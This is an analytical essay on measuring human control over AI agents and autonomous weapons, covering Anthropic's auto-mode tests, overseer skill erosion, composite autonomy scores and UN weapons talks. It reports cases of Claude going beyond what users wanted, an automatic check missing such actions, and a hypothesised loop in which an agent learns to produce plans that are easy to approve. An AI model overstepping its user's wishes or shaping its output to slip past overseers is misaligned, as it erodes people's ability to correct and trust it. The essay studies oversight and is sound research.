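The testers had less to lose than most users, since they were working in a test environment on somebody else's code. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, because those who click through quickly would get there sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious, and the design comes much closer to measuring effective control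 than an approval rate does.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

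In an earlier test of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the automatic check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. The software blogger Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but stresses that it let through 11% of dangerous commands in the larger test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

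Whether auto mode increases human control depends on whose control counts. The individual user no longer decides on each action. Auto mode's check enforces rules that Anthropic wrote and that users or their employers can extend, which makes it a form of control by design. Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans, so a user who never approves anything may now just not have changed the default.

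### Do overseers lose their skills?

All these studies compare people or systems over fairly short periods. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent gradually makes a person worse at supervising it. They start from a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases in which they have to step in.

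With AI agents, they expect the decline to reinforce itself. A programmer who no longer writes code finds it harder to judge the agent's code. Tired of approval requests, she accepts whatever sounds confident. If the agent's developer treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent learns to produce plans that are easy to skim and approve, which give her even less reason to think.

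Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole loop is thin. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and collected no new data. Some of the studies they cite concern other activities, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They also cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shortcut is risky because an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so people also have to review how it worked, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) explains. But developers could take the shortcut because of time pressure as easily as because of lost skill.

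The testers' declining refusals don't settle whether supervision erodes skill either. The decline happened within a single session, which looks more like habit or fatigue, and it might have reversed after a night's sleep. Anthropic's June figures show that skill is valuable when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success with hard evidence, compared with 4% of novices'. To find out whether supervision erodes that skill, researchers would have to test the same people again after months of using agents.

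Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Kaber describes a similar problem in driving. Automation already handles many simple hazards, but drivers must still handle moderately difficult ones. If drivers lose the skills for those hazards before engineers can automate them, for a time neither the car nor the driver will handle them well.

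Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but these would not solve the problem alone, because an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it. Their proposals include planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, moving people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. If these measures succeed, people will keep more control even though the agent is as autonomous as before.

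### Which versions of the relation survive

If "human control" means the control a person exercises at the moment of action, then it falls by definition as machine autonomy rises. But we can't use this definition to predict which mistakes a person could stop.

Human control does not fall with machine autonomy as a strict empirical law, because control can differ at the same level of autonomy. Anthropic's testers all had to approve the same agent's actions, but they refused dangerous ones less often late in a session than early on. Whatever the cause, their effective control varied while the agent's autonomy stayed the same.

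A looser version of the claim is that control usually falls when autonomy rises and the people, information and time available stay the same. The laboratory experiments support this for people taking over after a breakdown. There is too little evidence to tell whether it holds for experienced professionals. With AI agents, the loss may sometimes be small because people had little effective control to begin with. A user who stops approving individual actions gives up all her nominal control over them, but if she was only as good at catching dangerous commands as the average tester, she would have stopped about one in seven.

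That is also a problem for using the relation as a convenient simplification. A regulator who relied on it might require human approval for every action in order to lower the agent's level of autonomy, and users might then approve nearly everything. Anthropic advises governments against such a requirement and suggests asking whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company would benefit if governments followed this advice, but its testers' results support it.

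A better experiment would have the same programmers approve every action in one condition, approve only the plan in another, and just watch and interrupt in a third, with the same mistakes planted in each. If they caught fewer mistakes at each step towards autonomy, that would be the first strong evidence from AI agents for the looser version of the claim. The planning figures suggest that they might catch the most mistakes when approving only the plan, at least for mistakes that are visible in it.

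## Can the dimensions be combined into one score?

People can make most of the planning decisions for an AI agent but hardly check what it does, so a single score for their control would have to combine two very different facts. Regulators and designers still have good reasons to want one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for a measure of autonomy: assessing risk, choosing safeguards, and dividing liability between users and developers. Each use leads to a decision, such as whether to allow an agent or which of several agents to buy.

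Suppose a company is choosing among three AI agents to pay its suppliers. An evaluator rates each one from 0 to 10 on how much control it would leave the finance manager.

| System | Setting goals | Reviewing actions | Stopping the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| R | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 |

With P, the manager can set detailed rules for payments and halt the agent at once, but she can hardly see what it is paying for. With Q, she can see each payment clearly, but her rules are cruder and the agent takes longer to stop. R is a slightly worse version of Q.

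To get the totals, the evaluator had to put the dimensions on a common scale, decide how much each one counts, and choose a rule for combining them. Each choice can change which system gets the highest total.

### Choosing the weights

P beats Q by 19 to 18 if the three dimensions count equally. If reviewing counts double, the same scores put Q ahead of P by 26 to 21, and R also beats P, with 23. If the other two dimensions share the remaining weight equally, Q overtakes P once reviewing gets more than about 37% of the total, only slightly above the third it gets under equal weighting.

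*Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains that in a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one dimension can replace another. With equal weights, one extra point for stopping makes up for one point lost on reviewing, and the evaluator should ask whether the finance manager would accept that trade.

Designers of such scores seldom have evidence for the weights they choose. According to *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016), most composite indices use equal weights with only a brief justification. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether robots stay within their authority, has 22 weights, equal by default within each group, and acknowledges that none of them has been calibrated. It recommends ranking the robots under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals. This check takes little work, and it would flag a reversal between P and Q.

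Statistical methods can also supply weights, but those weights may not be sensible. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) tried 17 methods on ten invented countries. One method, principal component analysis, bases its weights on how the indicators vary together. It gave first place to a country with the worst figures for both carbon emissions and material use, because it gave the environmental indicators negative weights. The same could happen with P, Q and R. Reviewing is high where the other two ratings are low, so the method would give it the opposite sign, and better reviewing could lower a system's score.

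### Relabelling the ratings

The totals also depend on the distances between ratings, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. No system in the table has a 6, so the evaluator can relabel every 5 as a 6 without changing the order of any two ratings. With the weights still equal, P keeps its total of 19, but Q becomes (6, 8, 6) and now wins with 20.

The evaluator may have had a reason for choosing 5 and not 6, but to defend the original total, she would have to show that the step from 5 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9 on all three dimensions. Measured quantities would help, such as the share of planted wrong payments that the manager catches and the number of seconds the manager needs to halt the agent, because a percentage point or a second is the same size anywhere on its scale. Somebody would still have to decide how many seconds are worth one percentage point of wrong payments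 caught.

### Ranking without weights

Q is better than R on goals and reviewing and equal to it on stopping, so Q never scores below R, whatever non-negative weights the evaluator chooses and however she relabels the scale. P is better than both on goals and stopping but worse on reviewing, so she can't rank it against either without weights.

This is a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) recommends partial orders for this kind of data because different situations can get the same composite score.

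The drawback is that many pairs stay unranked. If ratings on d dimensions were independent and had no ties, the chance that one of two systems was better on every dimension would be

2^(1 − d).

If ratings on different dimensions were independent and had no ties, the chance that one of two systems would rate higher on every dimension would be 25% for three dimensions and less than 2% for seven. More pairs can be ordered with real ratings because they are correlated and contain ties. Cihon and colleagues rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for AI agents, on five attributes with three levels each, and did not combine the ratings into one score. Their ratings order 20 of the 45 possible pairs, counting two pairs with identical ratings. Five of the ten applications have no other application above them, so a regulator who wanted to inspect the most autonomous ones could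 start with those five.

These orderings are only as reliable as the ratings, since changing one rating can affect whether two applications can be ordered at all. The three raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 on how an application coordinates its agents but only 0.30 on what actions it can take.

Rough weights are often enough for the pairs that remain. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score states' control over cyber weapons that choose their own targets on five dimensions: understanding the weapon, predicting it, overriding it, having time to intervene and auditing it afterwards. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, scores at least as high as the self-spreading NotPetya on every dimension except auditing, so the scores alone don't rank the two. But if the other four dimensions had equal weights, NotPetya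 would rank higher only if auditing had more than about 83% of the total weight, which hardly anyone would propose. For P and Q the threshold is 37%, and reasonable people will choose weights on both sides of it.

### Averages, majorities and weakest links

The evaluator must also decide how far a high rating on one dimension can make up for a low rating on another. With an average, each point gained on one dimension offsets a fixed loss on another. With a geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the three ratings multiplied together, a further drop in a weak rating takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset the lower that rating already is. A weakest-link rule uses only the lowest rating, so higher ratings on the other dimensions cannot make up for it.

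| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.33 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Geometric mean | 5.24 | 5.85 | 5.19 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 5 | 4 |

P ranks first, second or last depending on the rule. In the comparison by da Silva Vieira and colleagues, 13 of the other 16 methods ranked the countries much as a plain average did, and most of the changes in rank came from a few countries with very uneven profiles. So the rule may matter little for a group of systems with balanced profiles, but it matters a lot for a system as uneven as P.

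The evaluator could avoid distances by asking which system is better on more dimensions. P beats Q on two of the three dimensions and also beats R on two, so P comes first, and relabelling can't change this. But P would still come first even if its rating for reviewing were 0. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues used majority rules, the country with the worst environmental figures came sixth out of ten, whereas most methods that account for the size of a shortfall put it ninth or tenth.

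Liu and colleagues' risk tiers and the Delft researchers' evaluation cascade both use the weakest-link rule, which also needs only the order of the ratings and puts P last. So two rules that respect the limits of ordinal data disagree completely about P. We can't choose between them on statistical grounds, because the choice depends on whether control over payments is possible at all without a decent view of them.

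A weakest-link rule, which uses the lowest dimension score as the overall score, makes sense when every dimension is necessary for control. Otherwise it discards useful information, since (9, 2, 8) gets the same score as (2, 2, 2).

### Can a strong veto make up for poor information?

P combines an excellent stop with a very poor view. Suppose, for illustration, that its 2 for reviewing means the manager recognises 20% of wrong payments in time, and its 8 for stopping means she can halt 80% of the ones she recognises. If she halts only payments she knows to be wrong, she prevents

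0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

of them. On the same assumptions, she would prevent 40% with Q. Even a perfect stop would only get P to 20%, so a strong veto can't make up for poor information when she has to pick out individual bad actions.

But she could also freeze all payments whenever something seems wrong, without knowing which ones are bad. Let b be the share of payments that are wrong, H the loss from each wrong payment and D the cost of delaying a good one. A freeze is worthwhile if

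bH > (1 − b)D.

If 1% of payments are wrong and each wrong payment loses the company €5,000, the freeze saves an average of €50 per payment. She should freeze payments if delaying one costs €10, but not if it costs €100.

A strong veto can therefore make up for poor information when stopping everything is safe and causes little disruption, and when some warning, such as a supplier's complaint, arrives before most of the harm. It can't when stopping is dangerous, as with software that runs a patient's ventilator, or when the money is gone before anyone notices. Even a well-timed freeze only lets the manager decide whether the agent makes payments, not who receives them. An average would let a strong veto offset poor information by the same amount for the payments office and the ventilator.

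### Four authorities, five levels

Some frameworks combine dimensions without adding them up. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general template for describing how people and AI agents share the work of building software. The template gives each participant an autonomy level based on four kinds of authority.

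| Level | Carry out tasks | Split tasks up | Start new tasks | Reorganise the collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | No, only suggests | No | No | No |
| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An analyst can read the level from the agent's row without choosing any weights. The order of the levels is also sound, because each level includes every authority of the levels below it.

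Agents that don't match a row in the table are difficult to score. Four yes-or-no authorities allow 16 combinations, and the table covers only four. An agent that may carry out tasks and split them up, but not start new ones, falls between AL2 and AL3. One that may only start tasks, for example by reporting bugs for people to fix, can't be ranked above or below AL2. Hasan and colleagues call their four dimensions non-redundant, but splitting tasks and starting them always go together in the table, so the levels don't distinguish between them.

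A cautious analyst could assign each agent the lowest level that includes all its authorities. This would put the bug reporter at AL3, alongside agents that can rewrite the software themselves. A safety officer might accept that rating, but the bug reporter's developer probably wouldn't.

The levels also depend on more than the four authorities. AL3 requires people to approve critical decisions, and this requirement arguably matters more to human control than the rest of the row. An agent that has the same authorities but doesn't need this approval doesn't fit any of the levels.

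Hasan and colleagues assign a level to an agent for each task, not one level for everything it does. In their example, a tool for planning software, the agents playing the developer and the tester are at AL1 when they suggest requirements and AL2 when they prioritize them. A single score for the whole agent would require combining its levels across tasks.

### The case for a summary score

The best argument for a summary score is that people have to choose between systems anyway. A company that buys P instead of Q has accepted some trade-off between reviewing and the other dimensions, even if nobody wrote it down. A summary score with published weights makes that trade-off explicit, so others can criticise it.

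A fixed purpose can also make the weights testable. Suppose the company only wants to prevent wrong payments, and tests suggest that each point for reviewing prevents three a month, while each point for goals or stopping prevents one. With weights of 1, 3 and 1, Q scores 34 and P scores 23. These weights are estimates that the company can correct if later tests give different results. The calculation still assumes that every point on a dimension prevents the same number of wrong payments, which the tests would also have to show.

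A score designed for one purpose can be badly wrong for another. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes an index for personal AI agents that falls whenever an agent takes more work to oversee, if the value it delivers stays the same. This is reasonable for someone who wants to save time, but a regulator who wants people to oversee the agent might need a score that rises with that work.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, leave the weights to the user. Their autonomy score is

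w₁ × (share of tasks the agent creates itself) + w₂ × (share of tasks it does without consulting anyone),

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that invents all its own tasks and asks about every one scores 0.5. So does an agent that only does what people assign and never asks about anything. A manager worried about unwanted projects and one worried about unchecked actions would want to know which agent they had. The score also counts consultations without considering whether they could change anything. In the test that Trumpler and colleagues ran, the "user" was a short program that approved every request.

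Developers will also try to raise any score that buyers or regulators use. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out, an average rewards whichever improvement is easiest. P's developer could add a point to the total by improving its goal settings from 9 to 10 and leave reviewing at 2.

One practical way to test whether a summary is good enough is to rank the systems under several defensible weights and rules, then report each system's range of ranks. If the ranges are narrow, a simple score will do. Under the rules above, Q is always first or second, while P ranks anywhere from first to third, so a buyer should see P's profile before its score.

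### Profiles with minimum thresholds

A regulator often needs only to decide which systems to allow, not to rank them. She can keep the profile and set a minimum for each dimension. If every minimum is 4, P fails on reviewing, and Q and R pass. If the company then wants the better of the two, it can choose Q without weighting the dimensions, because Q is at least as good as R on all of them. Relabelling doesn't affect the result, provided the regulator relabels the minimums too.

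Nayak and colleagues show why a pass mark for the total isn't enough. For a target with an 85% chance of being civilian, their pass mark is 0.875. A weapon with full marks on four dimensions and 0.60 for the override gets a total of 0.88 and passes, although their standard for the override is about 0.93. They therefore require a check on each dimension as well as on the total.

Separate ratings also preserve differences that a regulator may care about. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* gives the AI agents Hermes and Manus the same average, 2.43 out of 5, for self-directed behaviour during a user's task. When they are idle, Hermes averages 1.86 and Manus 0.71. The scale keeps the two averages separate, and a regulator concerned about what agents do when nobody is using them would need the idle average.

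Using thresholds alone, a system can barely meet every minimum and still pass, despite being mediocre throughout. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses this problem in a procedure for deciding whether a bank should automate a job. The procedure scores four risks from 0 to 1, including the loss of expert knowledge and the loss of customers' trust. Each score must be below 0.70, and their weighted average must then be below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk passes the separate checks but fails on the average.

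In this procedure, a failed check also indicates a remedy. If the main problem is customers' trust, the AI assists and a person decides, and if it is exposure to regulation, the AI does the work under human supervision. The bank couldn't choose between these remedies from an average of 0.65 alone. The procedure still uses some weights, though, because each of the four risk scores is a weighted sum of three smaller ones.

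Someone also has to set the minimums, and whether a system near a minimum passes can depend on who rates it. The only system that passed Nayak and colleagues' mark was a hypothetical defensive one, which they scored at 0.91. When a language model applied the same scoring rules in three separate runs, the system scored between 0.80 and 0.82 and failed. A regulator could reduce this problem by defining the minimum as a test result, such as the finance manager catching at least 70% of planted wrong payments. If several systems passed and none was at least as good as the others on everything, the company could use a weighted score to choose among them.

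## Should measurement start from the human side?

A rule that the finance manager must catch at least 70% of planted wrong payments starts from the person, whereas the ten-level scale starts from the computer and defines the person's role as whatever is left. Firlej and Taeihagh want regulators to start from the person because they think "autonomy" is too vague to regulate. Some of their critics want a better measure of the human's part, while others doubt that it can be measured separately or is worth asking about.

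### Why start with people?

Firlej and Taeihagh list three factors that affect whether people call a machine autonomous: how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with uncertain surroundings, and how well it handles the decisions its mission requires. A machine can rate high on one factor and low on another. A robot vacuum cleaner rarely needs an operator but gets stuck on a sock, while a rescue robot may find its way through rubble but ask its operator to confirm every turn. A lawmaker who wanted stricter rules for the more autonomous machine would first have to decide which of the two is more autonomous.

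Starting from the human side makes changes in the human role easier to find. Suppose a taxi company moves its safety drivers out of the cars and into an office, where each watches ten cars. If the software stays the same, a rating of the machine's abilities won't change. But a regulator who looks at the human role can see what changed and what to ask for, such as a reliable radio link and a limit on the number of cars per person.

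Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that technical standards for direct control should cover operators' qualifications, override functions and communication links, and that standards for indirect control should cover how to test and certify the machine. The bodies that write standards for AI had paid less attention to direct control.

International law also requires people, as Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, because it rests on human accountability and its institutions need human beings to address. The draft rules in the UN weapons talks likewise recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the talks.

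This legal argument supports naming someone responsible more than it supports measuring her control. A legislature could make the taxi company pay for every injury its cars cause, without asking how much control anybody had. Measurement matters more when a court is deciding whether to punish an individual, because it would be unfair to convict an operator for something she couldn't have prevented.

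A bigger problem for Firlej and Taeihagh is that "control" may be no clearer than "autonomy". In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that to control something can mean to check it or to take it over completely. SAE avoided the general term when it defined its levels of driving automation. The US Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in securities law. Two international courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before the group's actions count as the state's own.

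Firlej and Taeihagh can answer that rules needn't mention control at all. A law can require a licensed person in the driver's seat with a working override. Smith similarly recommends describing the goals, inputs and processes that people have fixed, and then who has authority over the rest. So starting from the human side helps only if it leads to specific claims about who can change what.

### The same role with a less predictable machine

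Two commanders can have the same role and the same stop button, but if one commander's weapon surprises even its makers, that commander surely has less control. This objection assumes that people can determine what a machine does only if they can roughly foresee its behaviour, and that machines that give people the same role can differ in how predictable they are. If both are true, a measure of the role alone omits predictability, which control depends on.

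Predictability is a problem for weapons that use machine learning. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a Pentagon roadmap that found existing test sites adequate only for systems with very limited autonomy, and a study that found conventional testing inadequate for software that learns. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, repeats a story about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned to recognise clouds instead, because its makers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. This kind of fault is common, though the story itself may be apocryphal.

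Firlej and Taeihagh can best answer the charge that they ignore the machine by pointing out that their concept of indirect control already includes reliability and predictability. An evaluator who starts from the human side therefore has to test the machine as well.

She should also distinguish reliability from predictability. Suppose weapons X and Y each fail in 10% of missions, so they are equally reliable. X fails only in fog, while Y's failures have no known pattern. If 10% of missions are foggy, a commander who knows about X's problem can cancel those missions and prevent all of its failures. Cancelling the same number of Y's missions would prevent only about a tenth of its failures.

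An evaluator could directly measure how well a commander predicts a weapon's behavior by describing 50 situations to her, asking what the weapon would do in each, and then running them in a simulator. A commander who gets 48 right has good grounds for deciding when to launch. The score would depend on both the commander and the weapon, since the engineers who built the weapon might predict it better than she does.

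Some researchers would move the human's part to an earlier stage. *Locating LAWS* (John Williams, 2021) describes a proposal by the engineer Missy Cummings for "meaningful human certification". She doubts that control at the moment of attack means much when operators are under pressure and short of time, and thinks people have a better chance of keeping a weapon under control while they are developing it. An evaluator would then need to test the certifiers too, for example by giving them a weapon with a known fault and seeing whether they approve it.

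### Judgement or control?

The United States has a different objection. Its delegation described an operator who approves recommended strikes by reflex. Such an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement. The delegation concluded that judgement is what matters, and added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States avoids the word "control" because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. That is why the Pentagon's directive asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the update ordered in June 2026 may have changed the wording.

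Part of this disagreement is about words. If a commander sets a weapon to attack only radar stations, the US delegation could say she has used automation to carry out her judgement, while Firlej and Taeihagh could call the same thing control by design.

The reflexive operator is a more serious case, but the example is ambiguous. If she has two seconds and a blurred picture, she lacks effective control as well as judgement, so the example only shows that nominal control isn't enough. If she has ten minutes and excellent pictures and still approves everything, she has effective control but doesn't exercise judgement. Judgement can also exist without control, as when a legal adviser considers every strike carefully but has no power to stop one.

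A tester can measure judgement as well as control. It isn't enough to count how many unlawful strikes an operator refuses, because someone who refused every strike would get full marks. A better measure subtracts one approval rate from another:

judgement score = P(approves | lawful) − P(approves | unlawful).

An operator who approves 98% of lawful strikes and 95% of unlawful ones scores 3 percentage points. An operator who approves 90% of lawful strikes and 15% of unlawful ones scores 75 points. Anyone who approves everything, refuses everything or decides by tossing a coin scores about 0.

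The tester could then find out why a score is low by repeating the test with more time and clearer pictures. If the score rises from 3 to 60, the operator lacked the time or information to judge. If it stays at 3, she probably lacked the skill or motivation, and giving her more control wouldn't help.

Lack of time is likely part of the problem in many existing systems. Bode reports that operators of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise a shot. Schwarz summarises the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between deliberative reasoning, which people need for hard moral decisions, and automatic reasoning, in which people think fast and tend to ignore doubt and missing evidence. Operators have less chance to deliberate when a system works faster.

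In the UN talks, negotiators tried to cover both ideas with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that states were still debating its meaning in September 2025. The phrase was still in the draft that ThePrint described in March 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, or "meaningful human control", and said the choice of term was less important.

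That phrase is not an agreed standard. The experts adopted their final report on September 4, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In October, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reported that wording on human control and protection had dropped out of the text. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye holds that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

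On November 21, 2026, the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons gave the experts two more years to draft an international instrument. They postponed the decision on whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

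The drafters therefore still have to choose which words to use. If they keep both "judgment" and "control", they could ask for evidence of judgment, that operators can tell a bad strike from a good one, and separate evidence of control, that operators can stop a bad strike.

### Which humans?

Williams thinks researchers and diplomats have skipped the question of who the human in control is supposed to be. Deciding what makes control meaningful requires some idea of that person, and he argues that they have assumed a rational, Western, white man. They leave out the knowledge of the people most likely to live where armed forces use autonomous weapons, many of whom already have experience of armed drones. Those people will have no say in where the weapons go, how they operate or who answers for mistakes.

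Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, proposes in the title of her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) to expand the frame of meaningful human control "from military operations to democratic governance". An evaluator who followed this proposal would presumably ask whether voters and legislators can decide how their armed forces use such weapons, and whether they know enough to do so.

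Advocates of measurement can reply that these are reasons to rate control separately for each group. The table gives such ratings for an imaginary armed drone.

| Person or group | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Operator | Can cancel a strike within 20 seconds |
| Commander | Chooses the area and the hours |
| Legislators | Can stop the funding, if they know about the missions |
| Farmer who lives in the area | Nothing |

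The drone would have the same level on a scale of machine autonomy no matter what the farmer could do. A measure that starts from people can record that he has no control, but only if someone thinks to ask about him.

Williams would probably find this reply too easy, because the evaluator still decides what counts as control and chooses the columns. People who live under drones might care less about vetoes on strikes than about whether the aircraft circle their village at night. He wants researchers to learn from such communities and follow their lead, and he deliberately doesn't predict what the researchers would find. Until someone does that research, it is hard to know how different the resulting measure would be.

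Starting from the human side can also harm the person identified as being in control. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Bode applies the idea to people in the loop, who may only seem to be in control but are still likely to be treated as the main moral decision-makers.

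This is a strong objection to measures of nominal control, since they can make a helpless operator look powerful. But a measure of effective control could help defend her. Suppose a weapon makes 100 mistaken attacks. The operator has a veto over each one, but tests show that she had a realistic chance of stopping only ten. If investigators blame her for 70 of the attacks, they blame her unfairly for at least 60.

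### When the machine restrains the person

Smith considers how machines can restrain people, whereas most discussions of control are about how people can restrain machines. A device that reduces someone's control could save lives. For example, a smart lock can stop a stranger from firing a gun, a virtual fence can stop a weapon from targeting a hospital, and a speed limiter can stop a driver from going too fast.

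Smith worries that support for human control will make such devices harder to introduce. He assumes that people are fallible too, and that anyone who treats human authority as good in itself will see a restraint on it as a loss. Road traffic law provides some evidence for the second assumption. Two treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. States amended one of them to say that a car's automatic systems satisfy this if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment exempts systems that meet international vehicle regulations, but otherwise it protects the driver's power to switch off systems that may be there for her safety.

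The military has sometimes shown the same preference. Early in the Cold War, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards that might make nuclear weapons harder to use in a war. The Air Force denies a popular story that the command set the launch code to eight zeros.

Measuring human control doesn't commit anyone to maximising it. A speed limiter reduces a driver's control over her speed, and a good measure should show this. A regulator can still decide that the limiter is worthwhile, and may also notice that the control has moved to the people who chose the limit.

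Smith's other point is harder to answer, because the difference between restraining an attack and starting one can disappear. Let D be everything in the area that a pilot chooses, and T everything that a weapon's software would classify as a tank. One weapon attacks the whole area but spares anything that isn't a tank. Another searches the area and attacks any tanks it finds. Both hit

D ∩ T,

the objects that are in both sets. A rater could say that the pilot decided to attack in the first case and the machine did in the second, although the same vehicles are on fire. Smith gives the real example of Israel's Harpy, which flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives into them. It could fit either description.

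The solution is to rate what people can change and ignore the description. With both weapons, the pilot chose D and the engineers determined T. She couldn't spare a particular tank or add a truck, so her control over individual targets was the same.

Smith also suggests that people and machines could supervise each other, as in cars that check whether the driver is alert. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10% of unlawful attacks. Her employer adds an automatic check that also misses 10%, independently of her, and an unlawful attack now goes ahead only if both miss it. If she stays as careful as before, 1% of unlawful attacks get through, but this rises to 6% if she relies on the check and starts missing 60%.

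The operator herself now contributes much less, yet she and the check together do better than she did alone. Even if she approved everything, only 10% of unlawful attacks would get through, the same share as when she worked alone. But Smith points out that someone who trusts such a check may be more willing to start attacks. If she started twice as many unlawful attacks and approved them all, twice as many would get through as when she worked alone.

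### Can anyone measure the human's part separately?

Some critics think it is a mistake to treat the person and the machine as separate. Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army project meant to help tank crews find and engage targets three times faster. Its software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The crew makes the choice, but the software determines the options and how much time they have to think. Schwarz therefore sees the human as part of the system as well as its controller.

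Others make the same point about technology in general. In *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber argue that people and learning machines constantly adjust to each other and together produce agency, the ability to act. Bode, partly in work with Anna Nadibaidze, calls this "distributed agency". Bode adds that the machine's side is already partly human, because people designed it and labelled its data.

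The argument against separate measurement can be set out as follows:

1. What an operator notices and considers depends on the machine she is using.
2. What the machine does depends on its designers, the people who labelled its data and the operators who respond to it.
3. So neither has a fixed contribution that an evaluator could measure alone and add to the other's.

An example shows how much of this is right. Suppose a unit tests a human reviewer and an automatic check on 100 planted unlawful strikes, separately and then together. The table shows how many they prevent.

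| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the reviewer** | 0 | 30 |
| **With the reviewer** | 20 | 80 |

The reviewer alone prevents 20 strikes, and the check alone prevents 30. Together they prevent 80, which is 30 more than the sum of the two, perhaps because the check highlights details that she can interpret and it can't. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would split those extra 30 equally, crediting the reviewer with 35 strikes and the check with 45. But nothing in the test shows that an equal split is correct.

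So the critics are right that nobody can simply discover the human's share of a joint result. Douer and Meyer's causal share has a similar difficulty with information that only the human and machine together provide. But the test shows how much difference the reviewer makes. If she leaves and the check stays, the unit prevents 30 unlawful strikes instead of 80. A regulator deciding whether to require a reviewer needs to know that difference of 50 but doesn't need to divide the credit.

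The difference will change if the reviewer and the machine adjust to each other, as Hälterlein and Weber expect. The unit would have to repeat the test after software updates and after the reviewer has had time to form habits.

Hälterlein and Weber also conclude that effective human control and clear responsibility don't appear feasible unless the military gives up the speed that automation provides. They reached this conclusion by examining a single screenshot from a program that demonstrates how pilots might supervise AI in the Future Combat Air System, a European project. This is thin evidence, but researchers could test the claim by slowing the system down in a simulator and checking whether pilots' judgement scores improve.

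Few of these critics want to abandon the idea of human responsibility. Schwarz says that moral agency in such systems "must fall fully to the human". She starts from the same theory of responsibility as tracking and tracing, but she thinks speed, opaque software and limited attention prevent operators from meeting its conditions. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) broaden the analysis to strengthen the case against automating weapons, partly by arguing that the law requires human accountability for killing.

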